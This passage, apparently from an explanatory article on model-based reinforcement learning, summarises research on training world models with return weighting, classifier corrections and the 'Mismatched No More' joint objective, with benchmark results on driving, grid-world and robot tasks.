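Haghgoo and colleagues tested the method on two driving tasks. In IcyRoad, a fast car is likely to swerve off the road in either direction, and in Intersection, an oncoming car turns left or right with equal probability. They used a Gaussian model and a mixture model that can represent several distinct outcomes. The table shows average returns over three runs:

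| Method | IcyRoad, Gaussian | IcyRoad, mixture | Intersection, Gaussian | Intersection, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, no correction | 0.71 | 5.34 | 62.67 | 29.58 |
| Return-weighted training only | 0.86 | 4.55 | 31.40 | 31.30 |
| Classifier only | 4.88 | 3.30 | 87.79 | 60.18 |
| Both | 2.32 | 7.94 | 46.76 | 97.72 |

Combining return-weighted training with the classifier worked best with the mixture model, but the classifier alone worked better with the Gaussian model. Return-weighted training without the classifier did worse than the baseline in two of the four comparisons. Haghgoo and colleagues suspect that return-weighted training biases the model, which is harmful if nothing corrects the bias. In the running example, a model with this uncorrected bias would give a value of 100 instead of 1.

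Some of these differences are uncertain because there were only three runs, and the random events in both tasks are common. Return weighting may also be dangerous when the rare event is a disaster. If a normal trip earns 100 and a crash earns 0, crashes have no weight in training, so the model leaves them out. The agent then depends entirely on the classifier to reduce the weight of normal trips from 1 to 0.99.

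### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, also use a classifier, but they train the model and the policy to maximise the same quantity. They prove that the logarithm of the expected return is at least as large as the expected discounted sum, under the learned model, of the modified reward

(1 − γ) ln r + ln[p(s′|s,a) / p̂(s′|s,a)] − (1 − γ) ln(1 − γ)

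The bound holds for any policy and model, provided all rewards are positive. The second term, which the agent estimates with the classifier, penalises transitions that are more common in the model than in reality.

In the version of the running example where the ordinary outcome pays 1, the state is worth 1.99. With the true model, a one-step version of the bound guarantees only exp(0.01 × ln 100), or about 1.05. With a model that gives the prize a probability of 0.503, it guarantees the full 1.99. This best model is again the true one weighted by return. It overestimates the probability of the prize, but the penalty keeps that optimism from inflating the guaranteed value.

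In a small grid world with random movement, the method solved the task faster than Q-learning with a perfect model. Its learned model changed the random movements so that they tended to lead towards the goal. In another grid world, the model was too coarse to represent obstacles, but the penalty kept the agent away from them. Without the penalty, the agent tried to walk through a wall.

The penalty reduced performance on more complex robot tasks, apparently because it discouraged exploration. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore kept the new model objective but trained the policy on ordinary rewards. On three locomotion tasks, this version performed about as well as MBPO, which trains its model on likelihood. It outperformed MBPO on all four tasks with a robotic hand, and a model-free agent on two of them.

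On one of the hand tasks, it also outperformed value-aware learning, which did poorly. That poor result may have come more from the implementation than from the loss, since Voelcker and colleagues later found that iterative value-aware learning matched or outperformed MuZero's loss in newer agents. A 2023 paper by Ghugare and colleagues continues the approach of *Mismatched No More*.

Without the penalty, the bound no longer applies. In the example with an ordinary reward of 1, the optimistic model gives a value of about 51 instead of 1.99. In a deterministic environment, the ideal model would equal the true one, so this error would not occur. But Eysenbach and colleagues found unrealistic optimism even in deterministic tasks, which they attribute to the networks' limited capacity. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would move towards the robot's gripper before the gripper touched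 it.
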